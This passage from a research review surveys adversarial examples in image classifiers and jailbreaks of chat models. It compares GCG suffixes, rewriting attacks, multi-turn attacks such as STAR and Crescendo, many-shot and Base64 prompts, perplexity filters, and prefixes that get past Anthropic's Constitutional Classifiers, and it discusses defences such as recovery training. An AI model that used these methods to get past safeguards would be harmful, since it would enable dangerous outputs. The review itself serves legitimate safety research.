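The linear account also suggests why an adversarial image made for one network often fools another. A change only has to point in roughly the right direction, and networks that learn the same task tend to learn similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear one both misclassified an adversarial digit made for the deep network, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

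*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear around each picture. The straight path from a picture to its adversarial version crossed many separate linear pieces, and they were more densely packed than along random directions. The network is therefore not strictly linear around each picture, but neighbouring pieces may have similar slopes, in which case a linear approximation would still be fairly accurate. The success of a method that computes one gradient and takes one step suggests that this is often the case.

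### One pixel, and one pattern for every picture

The sum needs a very large number of small changes. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, instead changed a single pixel by any amount. Five numbers describe such an attack, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. They started with 400 random attacks on each picture. They then combined these to make new ones and kept whichever moved the classifier's probabilities further, repeating this up to 100 times. The method doesn't use gradients, so the attacker only needs to see the probabilities.

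They tested three networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and on a modified version with blurred, rotated and noisy copies.

| Network | Modified pictures, searched pixel | Modified pictures, random pixel | Original pictures, searched pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

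The figures for the original pictures are the better guide because the researchers used only pictures that the networks had classified correctly, whereas the modified set included some they already got wrong. On larger photographs from ImageNet, changing one pixel made AlexNet misclassify the image 16.0% of the time, with an average confidence of only 22.9% in the wrong label.

The attack changes only one pixel, but by a large amount. On average, it moved each of the pixel's colour values by between 123 and 158 steps out of 255. The linear sum still can't easily explain the attack, because in the worked example, moving all three values of one pixel across their full range would change the score by only about 0.03. Su and colleagues suggest that the accumulation of many small changes "might not be necessary" to explain why networks are so sensitive.

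More likely, some pictures were already close to being given another label. Changing one pixel often made a network label a cat as a dog but hardly ever as a car, and changing random pixels worked quite often on two of the networks. The refusal gap suggests the same for chat models, since a small change is enough to reverse two close scores. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) adds that a network vulnerable to faint, widespread changes may resist one-pixel changes, and vice versa, so the two kinds of attack may exploit different weaknesses.

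The one-pixel attack is striking because it works at all, but larger attacks worked better. On the modified pictures, success against the all-convolutional network rose from 68.7% with one pixel to 86.5% with three. For Network in Network, Su and colleagues list a success rate of 93.7% with the fast gradient sign method, compared with 35.2% for one pixel.

One faint pattern can also fool a network on most pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern v such that

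‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where k(x) is the network's label for picture x, ξ limits the size of the pattern and δ is the share of pictures on which it may fail. Their algorithm goes through a set of pictures one by one. If the current pattern doesn't change a picture's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to the pattern, and shrinks the result if it exceeds the limit.

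The researchers built the patterns from 10,000 training pictures and let them change each pixel value by at most 10 steps. The patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new pictures, depending on the network. A pattern made for one network, VGG-19, also changed at least 53% of the labels on each of the other five networks.

Most of the altered pictures ended up with one of a few dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues think these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible pictures, so a push in one direction moves many different pictures into those regions. Universal triggers in text also depend on something that many inputs share. Even after one of the networks was trained further on altered pictures, a new pattern fooled it 76.2% of the time, down from 93.7%.

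### Fragile features or faults in one network

These geometric accounts don't explain why a network should care about patterns that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the patterns are real evidence about what a picture contains. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

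E[ y × f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero,

so that its value tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it stays useful after the worst allowed change δ to each picture:

E[ min_δ y × f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ above zero.

Ordinary training rewards a network for using both robust and fragile features, as long as they are useful. The shape of a dog's ears might be a robust feature, and a faint texture might be a fragile one.

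To test this, Ilyas and colleagues changed each CIFAR-10 picture slightly so that a network saw it as a different class, then labeled the picture with that class. To a person, every label in the new training set looked wrong. The researchers trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. When they chose the wrong classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the test pictures correctly.

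They also gave every picture in a class, such as dogs, the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible shapes from this set would do worse than chance on normal pictures. The new network was right 43.7% of the time, well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The faint changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in normal pictures. If different networks learn the same fragile patterns, this also explains why an attack on one network can work on another.

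Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that this is the only cause, and they cite adversarial images that another researcher built without using such features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how common each kind of adversarial image is. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether a change that fooled the original also affected the copies. A change that uses a fragile feature of the data should affect them all, while one that affects only the original probably exploits a fault in that network's weights, which the researchers call a bug.

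The table shows the share of successful attacks that changed the copies' average prediction by less than 0.1 times the usual difference between pictures of the two classes. It covers a network with ordinary training and one trained by sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding weights that still work when changed slightly.

| Largest change to a value | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | Likely bugs, ordinary training | Likely bugs, sharpness-aware training |
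|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The smallest successful changes mostly exploited faults in one network, while larger ones mostly exploited features that the copies shared. Attacks that exploited faults were also easier to undo. When Crawford and colleagues deliberately built attacks that didn't affect the copies, flips, crops and small rotations restored the correct label 85.7% of the time. Ordinary attacks kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time after the same changes to the image.

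*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the account of Ilyas and colleagues. According to Crawford and colleagues, it argues that robust features alone can't make a network robust. Networks trained on pictures made to contain mainly robust features remain weak. In Crawford's tests, with changes of up to 8/255, one such network was right 2.0% of the time, while a network trained directly on attacks was right 61.6% of the time. But most successful attacks on the weaker network also affected its copies, so it had apparently learned fragile features again from pictures meant to exclude them.

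Crawford's test could also help explain one-token jailbreaks. If a token defeated only one of several copies of a chat model trained from different random seeds, the fault would be specific to that copy, but if it defeated them all, the cause would lie in the data or the training method. The experiments with the added space point towards the second explanation, because the space worked on several different models and its effect could be linked to numbered lists. However, those models differed in many ways besides their random seeds.

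### Where the comparison with text breaks down

In a picture with 150,528 values, an attacker can change every value by an amount too small to see, but in text an attacker can only replace one token with another. A 20-token request therefore has 20 places to make a change, and no change can be arbitrarily small.

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers. If an attacker could set those numbers freely, many small changes could add up as they do in a picture. But a user can only choose among the fixed lists in the vocabulary, and probably none of them closely matches the ideal change. This may be why the suffixes that made Llama-2 answer in points worked less often as text than when their numbers could be set freely.

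It is also why GCG has to test the replacements its gradients suggest. A gradient describes the effect of a very small step, but swapping a token is a large one. A one-token change is more like a one-pixel attack than a faint pattern, because it makes a single large change.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (a different team from the one behind the one-pixel attack) point out in *Mission Impossible* (2024) that any change to a text prompt is perceptible, so distance from the original prompt is a poor way to limit the attacker. They instead divide a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, which is the wording that asks for it. The attacker may change only the query. This definition allows both a three-paragraph role-play and a single added word, and it gives no reason to expect the shorter change to work better.

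An adversarial photograph of a dog succeeds when the network no longer recognises the dog, but a jailbreak has to leave the request understandable so that the model can answer it. Some internal measurements suggest that models still represent a request as harmful while they comply with it. A theory of jailbreaks therefore has to explain how changes to a prompt can affect the decision to refuse without changing the meaning of the request.

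### Refusal-escape directions

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, build such a theory. (This is not the team that restored neuron activity to make models safer.) They treat a prompt as the long list of numbers in its embeddings, which can change smoothly even though a user can't change them that way. Let g be the direction in which a small change would push the model most strongly from refusing towards answering. Let u be a direction of length 1 along which a change would affect the harmful meaning that the model reads in the request. Removing the part of g that lies along u gives

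R = g − (uᵀg) u.

A small step along R, a refusal-escape direction, makes the model more likely to answer a harmful request without changing what the request means. In an ideally trained model, R would be zero around every harmful request, because only a change in meaning could affect whether the model refuses.

The definition assumes that small changes affect the harmful meaning only along a limited set of directions, which may differ between inputs. It covers only very small changes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that meaning in a real model may depend on larger or more complicated ones.

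They prove that R is a sum of contributions from each type of component in the network, plus a contribution that arises at the end, called the terminal source. The terminal source exists when the direction that determines whether the model refuses or answers differs from the direction that carries the harmful meaning in the final layers.

A second theorem concerns whether R can be removed entirely without making the model less helpful. Removing it would require the attention and MLP components to behave in one exact way around harmful requests. The theorem assumes that this behaviour follows analytic functions. These are so smooth that if two of them agree on a small region, they must agree on the whole connected region around it. The components would then have to behave the same way for nearby harmless requests. If being helpful on those requests requires different behaviour, no setting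 of the weights can remove R and keep the model helpful on them. Chen and colleagues don't prove that real models face this conflict, and a useful defence might only need to make R small.

The researchers tested five Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-3 models with five attacks, including GCG suffixes and automated rewriting. For each combination of model and attack, they collected 100 pairs of a harmful prompt that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. They made the two prompts in each pair equally long by filling the gaps with placeholders, tokens whose embeddings contain only zeros. R was zero before they added placeholders to the harmful prompt and clearly above zero afterwards. They conclude that added tokens expose refusal-escape directions.

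This result follows largely from the choice of u, so it supports the power of a single added token less directly than it seems to. Because u is the direction of g for the original prompt, R had to be zero there. Suppose a prompt has only two numbers and g = (2, 1). Then u points along (2, 1), and nothing remains of g when we remove that direction. If adding a placeholder with one number changes g to (2, 1, 3), u has a zero in the new place, so R = (0, 0, 3). Any influence of the added position on refusal therefore counts as an escape, whether or not a change there would alter the meaning. A placeholder in a harmless rewording would pass the same test.

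In a second experiment, the researchers moved gradually from the placeholders to the real jailbreak and measured how much of the shift towards answering lay along R. The share was consistently close to 100%. These definitions guarantee a share of 100% for an attack that only adds tokens, because the whole change happens where u is zero, so the result is more informative for attacks that rewrite the request.

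Many of the prompts produced a harmful answer within the first 5% of the path, so a full token may be much more than is necessary. But these models rescale each position's vector before using it, so a token at 5% strength may give the first layer much the same input as a full one.

Chen and colleagues call their choices a reference setting. They say that future work should compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones and with harmless changes, and test whether suppressing R prevents jailbreaks. Until someone does this, refusal-escape directions clearly describe what a small attack on a chat model would have to exploit. The experiments do not show that one added token is especially good at exploiting them.

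### How much one token can control

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) offers a way to compare attacks on images and text by measuring how much the attacker can control. An image classifier receives 150,528 values and returns one of perhaps 1,000 labels. Fort hypothesizes that this mismatch makes the classifier vulnerable, because an attacker can change many more values than there are labels to control.

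In a language model, researchers can vary both how much of the input an attacker controls and how much output the attacker tries to force. Fort let an attacker freely set the vectors of the first few tokens and search for values that made the model continue with an exact string of random tokens. The longest string the attacker could force half of the time grew in proportion to the number of vectors the attacker controlled. In Pythia-1.4B, an open model, controlling one token's vector was enough to force about 120 tokens.

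To compare models, Fort converted everything to bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. If a vector has d numbers of p bits each, a vocabulary has V tokens, and one vector controls κ output tokens, then the number of input bits needed for each output bit is

χ = d × p / (κ × log₂ V).

For the smallest Pythia model, χ is 512 × 16 / (24.2 × 15.6), or about 22. Across five Pythia models, χ ranged from 15 to 25, even though the largest had 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. This supports the hypothesis, but Phi-1, a Microsoft model, needed 49 bits.

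These figures give a rough estimate of how much output one ordinary token can control. Choosing a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 supplies log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. If it takes 16 to 25 input bits to control one output bit, a token controls between about 0.6 and 1 bit. A choice between refusing and complying is one bit if the two are equally likely. One well-chosen token would therefore be roughly enough to settle that choice, but not to determine the answer that follows.

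Fort also tried replacing real tokens in the smallest Pythia model and needed about eight input tokens to control one output token. By that measure, each input token controls about 2 bits, which is more than the estimate from vectors but the same order of magnitude.

This is only an illustration. Fort measured control over exact random strings, and a jailbreak should be easier because any of a huge number of harmful answers would count as success. But a model is rarely equally likely to refuse and comply at the start. The refusal gap was narrow in one small chat model and very wide in another, so a token with enough influence to close the first gap could have far too little to close the second.

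The estimate also assumes that the attacker searches the vocabulary for the best token. But the space that defeated Vicuna didn't come from a search, and many other characters worked nearly as well. One space also decided the outcome of 100 different requests. In Fort's experiments, a perturbation that had to work on several texts at once controlled proportionally less of each, so a single token should not have been able to control 100 independent decisions. Vicuna's refusals evidently weren't independent and must have shared some condition that the space removed, but we can't identify that condition by counting bits.

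## Whether short attacks beat elaborate ones

A single space was enough to defeat Vicuna's safeguards, even though Fort's experiments suggest that each token an attacker chooses adds a little control over the reply, so longer attacks should be stronger. To compare short and long attacks fairly, researchers would need to attack one model with inputs that differ only in length, and have one judge score the same number of replies to each. A few experiments come close to this.

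### Changing only the length

In the clearest result, longer attacks succeeded more often. *LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) built suffixes that read like ordinary prose, often on a subject unrelated to the request, and tested them on Llama-2-7B. The success rate rose from 13.0% with 50 tokens to 19.5% with 100, 42.0% with 200 and 65.0% with 300.

Length alone helped very little. Similar paragraphs that no search had adapted to the request succeeded 2.0% of the time. The extra tokens probably help because they give the search more to adjust.

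One long suffix isn't necessarily better than several short ones. If six 50-token suffixes each had a 13% chance of success and failed independently, at least one would succeed 57% of the time (1 − 0.87⁶), not far below the 65% for a single 300-token suffix. The true figure would be lower, because some requests are harder than others and the suffixes would tend to fail on the same ones.

The pattern changes when an attacker builds a suffix on one model and uses it on another. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) built suffixes on Llama-2 and also tested them on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini Pro. Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama-2, but those of 5 to 20 tokens worked better on the other two. The researchers suggest that long suffixes overfit, meaning they adapt too closely to one model's attention patterns and tokenizer.

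This is good evidence for short attacks, because attackers often can't examine the model they want to break. But it compares strings of 5 to 60 tokens, all from the same kind of automated search, so it doesn't show that one added character would carry over to another model better than a well-written paragraph.

Attackers can also reduce overfitting without shortening the suffix. When Nurlanov and colleagues built suffixes of about 20 tokens on Llama-2 alone, 31.7% of attacks on Gemini Pro succeeded. Building suffixes of the same length on Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen together raised this to 51.2%, although success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 14.6% to 12.2%. Fluent wording seems to help too. In experiments by Li, Wang and Mao, 200-token prose suffixes transferred better than GCG's gibberish suffixes of the same length in eight of nine cases.

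On 13 open models, Li and Liu compared a single agreeable word at the end of a harmful request with the same word after a fluent phrase of a few dozen tokens. Adding the phrase raised the success rate on ten models, including from 12.9% to 67.5% on Qwen3-32B. It made almost no difference on one model and lowered the rate on two. All three were small, and on two of them the single word already worked more than half the time. Success also depended more on how far a suffix narrowed the refusal gap than on its length.

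### Optimised suffixes and automated rewriting

Comparisons between different kinds of attack are less consistent. In PAIR, an automated rewriting attack, a second language model revises the request after each refusal. In figures that Nurlanov and colleagues collected, PAIR's readable prompts did much worse than a string of gibberish on Llama-2, but better on Llama-3-8B. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite for Llama-3-8B, with gibberish doing better than PAIR.

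| Attack | Llama-2-7B, Nurlanov | Llama-3-8B, Nurlanov | Llama-3-8B, Li and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 43.9% | 9.0% | 34.5% |
| PAIR, rewriting | 9.8% | 24.4% | 18.7% |
| TAP, rewriting with several branches | 7.3% | 2.4% | Not tested |
| Optimised suffix inside a long template | 82.0% | 95.0% | Not tested |

The differences between the papers are probably due to their methods. Nurlanov and colleagues took the figures for these older attacks from two earlier papers. Most of their percentages for the two Llama models match a whole number of requests out of 41 (24.4% is 10 of 41), but 9.0% does not, so it probably comes from a different test. If so, the reversal on Llama-3 comes from comparing two attacks that were tested on different requests.

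Short and elaborate attacks can be combined. In the last row of the table, an optimised suffix placed inside a long handwritten template worked far better on both models than either GCG or rewriting.

Nguyen and colleagues ran their attacks on the same 50 requests and still found that the attacks' ranking depended on the judge. On Llama-2, PAIR scored 88% and GCG 34% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but under the stricter Qwen3 judge PAIR scored 8% and GCG 18%. PAIR could also generate up to nine replies for each request, while GCG had one.

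A science-fiction template in the same study also had one reply per request, which makes it a fairer comparison for GCG. Under the Qwen3 judge, the template had a higher success rate than GCG on Llama-2 (30% to 18%) and on the newer Qwen3-8B (50% to 28%). On Vicuna the two rates were almost equal, at 32% and 34%. However, under a third judge, a trained classifier, the template had no successes on any of the three models.

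The number of tries can also change which attack does better. Another rewriting attack initially beat the science-fiction template on Vicuna by 32 percentage points, but it trailed by 50 points after the researchers limited both attacks to five replies per request. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole change.

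Sometimes a small part of an elaborate attack accounts for most of its success. Machado and colleagues encoded harmful requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and added a sentence asking the model to open its answer affirmatively. This succeeded 96.2% of the time on the version of Zephyr with only supervised fine-tuning. The added sentence with an unencoded request succeeded 80.4% of the time, while the encoded request without the sentence never succeeded. On the DPO-trained version, encoding the request lowered success from 20.0% to 11.7%. But on a version of Mistral, encoding raised success from 22.9% to 85.2%, so the elaborate part sometimes helps.

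### Many examples and long conversations

In a many-shot attack, the prompt contains examples of a model answering harmful questions, and the attacker hopes the model will continue the pattern. Nguyen and colleagues put 20 examples before each request. Under the Qwen3 judge, the attack succeeded on 0% of requests to Llama-2, 2% to Qwen3-8B and 44% to Vicuna, which answered 24% of the requests even without an attack. GCG's 20-token suffixes did better on the first two models, at 18% and 28%, and worse on Vicuna, at 34%.

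This is one of the few cases where a short attack directly beat a very long one. However, the researchers' software limited Llama-2 and Vicuna to 2,048 tokens of context, or about 100 tokens per example, so the result doesn't show how well an attack with hundreds of examples would work on a model with a larger context.

Attacks that approach a forbidden subject gradually over a conversation succeed much more often. The table shows some results reported by Li, Zhang and colleagues, who call their own method STAR.

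| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 12.5% | 3.0% | 34.5% |
| PAIR, rewriting | 39.0% | 3.0% | 18.7% |
| Request disguised as code | 70.5% | 39.5% | 46.0% |
| Chain of Attack, conversation | 17.5% | 3.4% | 25.5% |
| Crescendo, conversation | 46.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| STAR, conversation | 94.5% | 74.0% | 89.0% |

Chain of Attack did about as badly as a suffix attack on Claude, so spreading an attack over a conversation doesn't guarantee success. The more successful conversational attacks also had more chances. STAR could use up to seven turns and try again when a turn went badly, and it counted as a success if any reply received the judge's highest score.

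The earlier conversation also affected the outcome, so extra chances don't fully explain STAR's success. On Llama-3-8B, sending each message without the earlier turns lowered STAR's success rate by 25.5 percentage points. Shuffling those turns also made the model less likely to comply with the same final question.

Some attacks described as multi-turn may still owe most of their success to one carefully written first message. *PsychJail* (2026) tested a persuasion attack with up to five turns on four models. The median success came on the first turn, and the average successful turn was between 1.20 and 1.37. This attack was trained with a reward for early success, so other conversations may take longer. But Li, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern inside Llama-3-8B. At the last layer, the strength of the refusal direction fell from 2.35 for the plain request to 0.13 after STAR's first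 turn, and the next two turns lowered it only slightly further.

### More technical requests

An attacker can also make the request itself more complex. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) sent 1,239 harmful requests to 15 open models with up to 120 billion parameters. They classed a request as complex if its technical vocabulary made it look like a specialist's question. Without a jailbreak, complex requests succeeded 50% of the time and simple ones 39%. Across 70 jailbreaks, the difference averaged about 9 percentage points, and it reached 26 for one kind of jailbreak.

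The requests in the two groups weren't matched pairs, so some of the difference may come from what they asked for. Technical vocabulary also isn't the same as length. Still, the result counts against the idea that a model is easiest to mislead when it has very little context, because the added detail seems to have made harmful requests look more legitimate.

The study also shows how much an attack's success can depend on the target model. One of the 70 jailbreaks had an average success rate of 73% across the models but only 6% on gpt-oss-20b. A program that learned from earlier replies which of the 70 to use succeeded on 49% of requests to that model. So when a famous role-play prompt fails, the attacker may just have picked the wrong prompt for a model that is still vulnerable to other elaborate attacks.

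### Filters that look for improbable text

Some attacks fail because a filter catches them before the model can reply. One common filter measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1}) ).

Li and Liu found a median perplexity of 23 for the fluent suffixes they examined and 29,885 for those from GCG. A perplexity of 23 means that each token was, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among 23 equally likely options.

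They then blocked every input with a perplexity above 1,000. The table gives average success over 13 models, counting a request as a success if any of eight suffixes worked on it. It also shows the effect of checking the models' replies with Llama Guard 3, a classifier.

| Kind of suffix | Typical length in tokens | No filter | Perplexity filter | Classifier on replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19 to 34 | 64.7% | 1.0% | 8.5% |
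| Random characters | 85 | 54.4% | 52.7% | 6.1% |
| Fluent phrases | 24 to 60 | 76.9% | 76.0% | 17.5% |

The experiment shows an advantage for fluency rather than brevity, since the fluent phrases were mostly longer than the gibberish. This advantage shrinks when a classifier screens the replies, because a harmful answer looks much the same whichever suffix produced it.

Short attacks do have an advantage against this filter, for a different reason. It averages over the whole input, so an ordinary request dilutes a strange suffix. Suppose a request has 20 tokens and a perplexity of 30, and every added token has a perplexity of 29,885. With 22 added tokens, the whole input has a perplexity of

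exp( (20 × ln 30 + 22 × ln 29,885) / 42 ) ≈ 1,100,

which is just high enough to block. With five added tokens it would be about 120, and with one it would be about 42. A filter of this kind could therefore stop most GCG suffixes and still miss a single odd character. Li and Liu note that a defender could measure the suffix separately, although they didn't test this.

Other filters recognise familiar attacks. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks from published papers, government testers and the company's bug-bounty programme, including role-plays, ciphers and a GCG suffix. Most, including some very elaborate ones, almost never got past Anthropic's latest classifier. Anthropic had already seen many of these attacks, so its developers could prepare for them. An unfamiliar attack of the same length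 might do better.

### Answers that are no use to the attacker

A jailbreak can also get past the refusal and still produce a useless answer. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that most of the jailbreaks it tested did not lead to good answers, and that earlier judges gave too much credit for mere willingness. Its scoring method, as Nguyen and colleagues write it out, is

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8,

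where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the reply is. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that is as vague and unconvincing as possible.

Jailbreaks that disguised the request in an unusual encoding seemed to make the model's answers especially poor. But a poor answer to a harmful request is hard to interpret, because the model may be unable to answer well or may still be partly refusing. It is also hard to check whether dangerous instructions would work.

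Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by training models to refuse harmless questions, such as mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to mark. They then applied eight jailbreaks. All of the jailbreaks got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. The researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. As a share of the original accuracy, it is

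tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues measured the tax for their 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of questions, mostly on biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to have a higher tax (rank correlation 0.69). The GCG suffix had almost no tax on any of the models.

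The correlation also appeared within both groups of jailbreaks, at 0.59 among the nineteen that used ciphers and 0.72 among the nine that didn't. Ciphers are both long and hard to read, so their difficulty could have explained the correlation instead of length, but perplexity added almost no information once the researchers accounted for length. Long jailbreaks therefore seem to burden the model in a way that short, strange strings don't.

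This gives short attacks an advantage, but the advantage is shrinking as models improve. The jailbreak tax averaged 33.1% across all the jailbreaks for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning. One reason is that stronger models can read ciphers that weaker ones can't. Performance still drops more on tasks that need more reasoning. In a preliminary test with a multi-step task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual safety training by an average of 40%.

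### What breaks the best-defended systems

In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), the head of the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute says that every system the team tested eventually failed, but that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models six months apart. This 42-fold increase is probably the 40-fold difference mentioned in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which says that attacks on the models with the strongest safeguards have to be longer and more sophisticated for some kinds of request.

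The added protection is uneven. Davies gives 5 hours for requests about biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so the difference depends mainly on how much work developers put into safeguards.

More recent reports describe similar results. In May 2026, the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The team broke another, unnamed system with a program that sent thousands of prompts.

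For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four leading models in July to find the cost of a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to break. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for either would cost at least $14,000. Costs varied more than a hundredfold across the four models.

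The strongest published attack on deployed classifiers, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, combines a simple input with an elaborate automated search. The search uses only whether the system blocked each input. The AI Security Institute developed the attack and believes it is the first automated one to defeat Constitutional Classifiers, the separate models Anthropic uses to check for dangerous requests and answers on some Claude models. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking these classifiers, with only one full success.

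The search produces a prefix that the attacker places before the request. When Zhu and colleagues tried such prefixes with 25 harmful biology prompts, between 92% and 100% got past the classifier, depending on the model. The prefixes lowered accuracy on the question sets by less than 5%. The researchers suspect that the prefix misleads the classifier while the main model ignores it and answers the question. The bypass rates count exchanges that the classifier failed to block, so they don't measure how many answers would have helped someone cause harm.

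Li and Liu came closest to testing minimal inputs on a recent commercial model. They built suffixes on small open models and tried them on Claude Haiku 4.5. The suffixes succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for a two-word agreeable opening, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Very short requests extracted a secret code from many 2026 models in the Nevan game, but the models' task there was to protect a line in a prompt, not to refuse help with a weapon. No one appears to have published a change of one or a few tokens that gets dangerous help from the best-defended systems.

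### The attempts that nobody publishes

The added space became well known because its effect was dramatic. Researchers and hobbyists must have tried a great many small edits that failed, but they rarely write these up, and nobody seems to have counted them. Published examples therefore can't show how often small edits work.

If people try enough edits, some can look impressive by chance. Suppose a model answers 5% of harmful requests without any edit, and someone tests 1,000 useless edits on 20 requests each. For each edit, there is about a 1.6% chance that the model answers at least four of the 20 requests, so about 16 edits would seem to raise the success rate to 20% or more. Most of those 16 would fall short of 20% when tested on new requests.

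Chance can't explain the space's success on Vicuna, and Lin and colleagues also reported the models on which it had no effect. But people remember the Vicuna result much better than the result for Llama-2, which kept refusing.

Automated searches also select their successes, on a much larger scale. The method of Nurlanov and colleagues examines hundreds of thousands of candidate strings before choosing a few. To guard against selection, researchers can test on requests that the search never used. When Li and Liu did this, the average success rate was 77.0% on 470 new requests, compared with 75.8% on the 50 used in the search.

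Selection can also make elaborate attacks look better than they are. Researchers who propose a new method usually tune it carefully and may copy the figures for competing methods from older papers. STAR came first on every model in its own paper's comparison, and so did the prose suffixes of Li, Wang and Mao in theirs. Statistical checks are also rare. Of the 40 papers on language model safety that Machado and colleagues reviewed, only about 10% used statistical methods to analyse success rates, and about 5% tested how much the rates varied.

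The age of an attack also matters. Once a role-play prompt becomes famous, developers can train models to refuse it and build filters that recognise it. A new one-character trick may then easily outperform the old role-play, but a newly written role-play might have done so too. A fair test would allow the same amount of time and number of tries for each kind of attack, on a model not previously exposed to either.

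## What defences reveal about the cause

Several weaknesses may be responsible for a successful attack, and the success alone doesn't show which. A defence that removes one suspected cause and leaves the others alone can help to separate them. If the explanation is right, attacks that depend on that cause should stop working and the rest should still work. But any extra safety training may block attacks simply by making the model refuse more often. A fair test therefore has to compare the defence with ordinary refusal training and count the harmless requests that the model refuses.

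### Teaching a model to return to a refusal

If safety training is shallow, meaning that it mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, it should be possible to deepen it. Qi and colleagues wrote training examples of a kind not found in ordinary safety training, in which a reply begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. In their illustration, the first step of a set of bomb-making instructions runs straight into a refusal, without a full stop between them.

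The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The loss for each example was

−log p(r | x, h_1, …, h_k),

where x is the request and k is the number of harmful tokens before the refusal. Half the time k was zero, and otherwise it was a random number up to 100. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers, so that it would keep its other habits. Afterwards the model's predictions differed from the base model's much further into harmful answers than before, so the training had changed the supposed cause.

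| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, Qi's 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, Qi's 330 instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The training removed most of the effect of prefilling and repeated sampling, which both depend on getting past the opening words. Suffixes still worked on nearly a fifth of the requests, which suggests that they do more than change the opening. The model became slightly less useful, with judges preferring its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the training.

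Qi's experiment included no comparison with ordinary refusal training, but Xie, Zhang and colleagues made one in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025). They trained four models on the same data with and without recovery examples. After ordinary refusal training, prefilling succeeded 82.7% of the time on Llama-3-8B, 64.5% on Llama-2-7B, 91.0% on Mistral-7B and 10.0% on Gemma-7B. With recovery examples, it succeeded at most 3.0% of the time on any of them. More practice at refusing therefore doesn't explain the improvement. On Llama-3, ordinary refusal training even raised the success rate of GCG suffixes from 24% to 62%. Compared with ordinary training, recovery examples made needless refusals less common on the two Llama models and more common on the other two.

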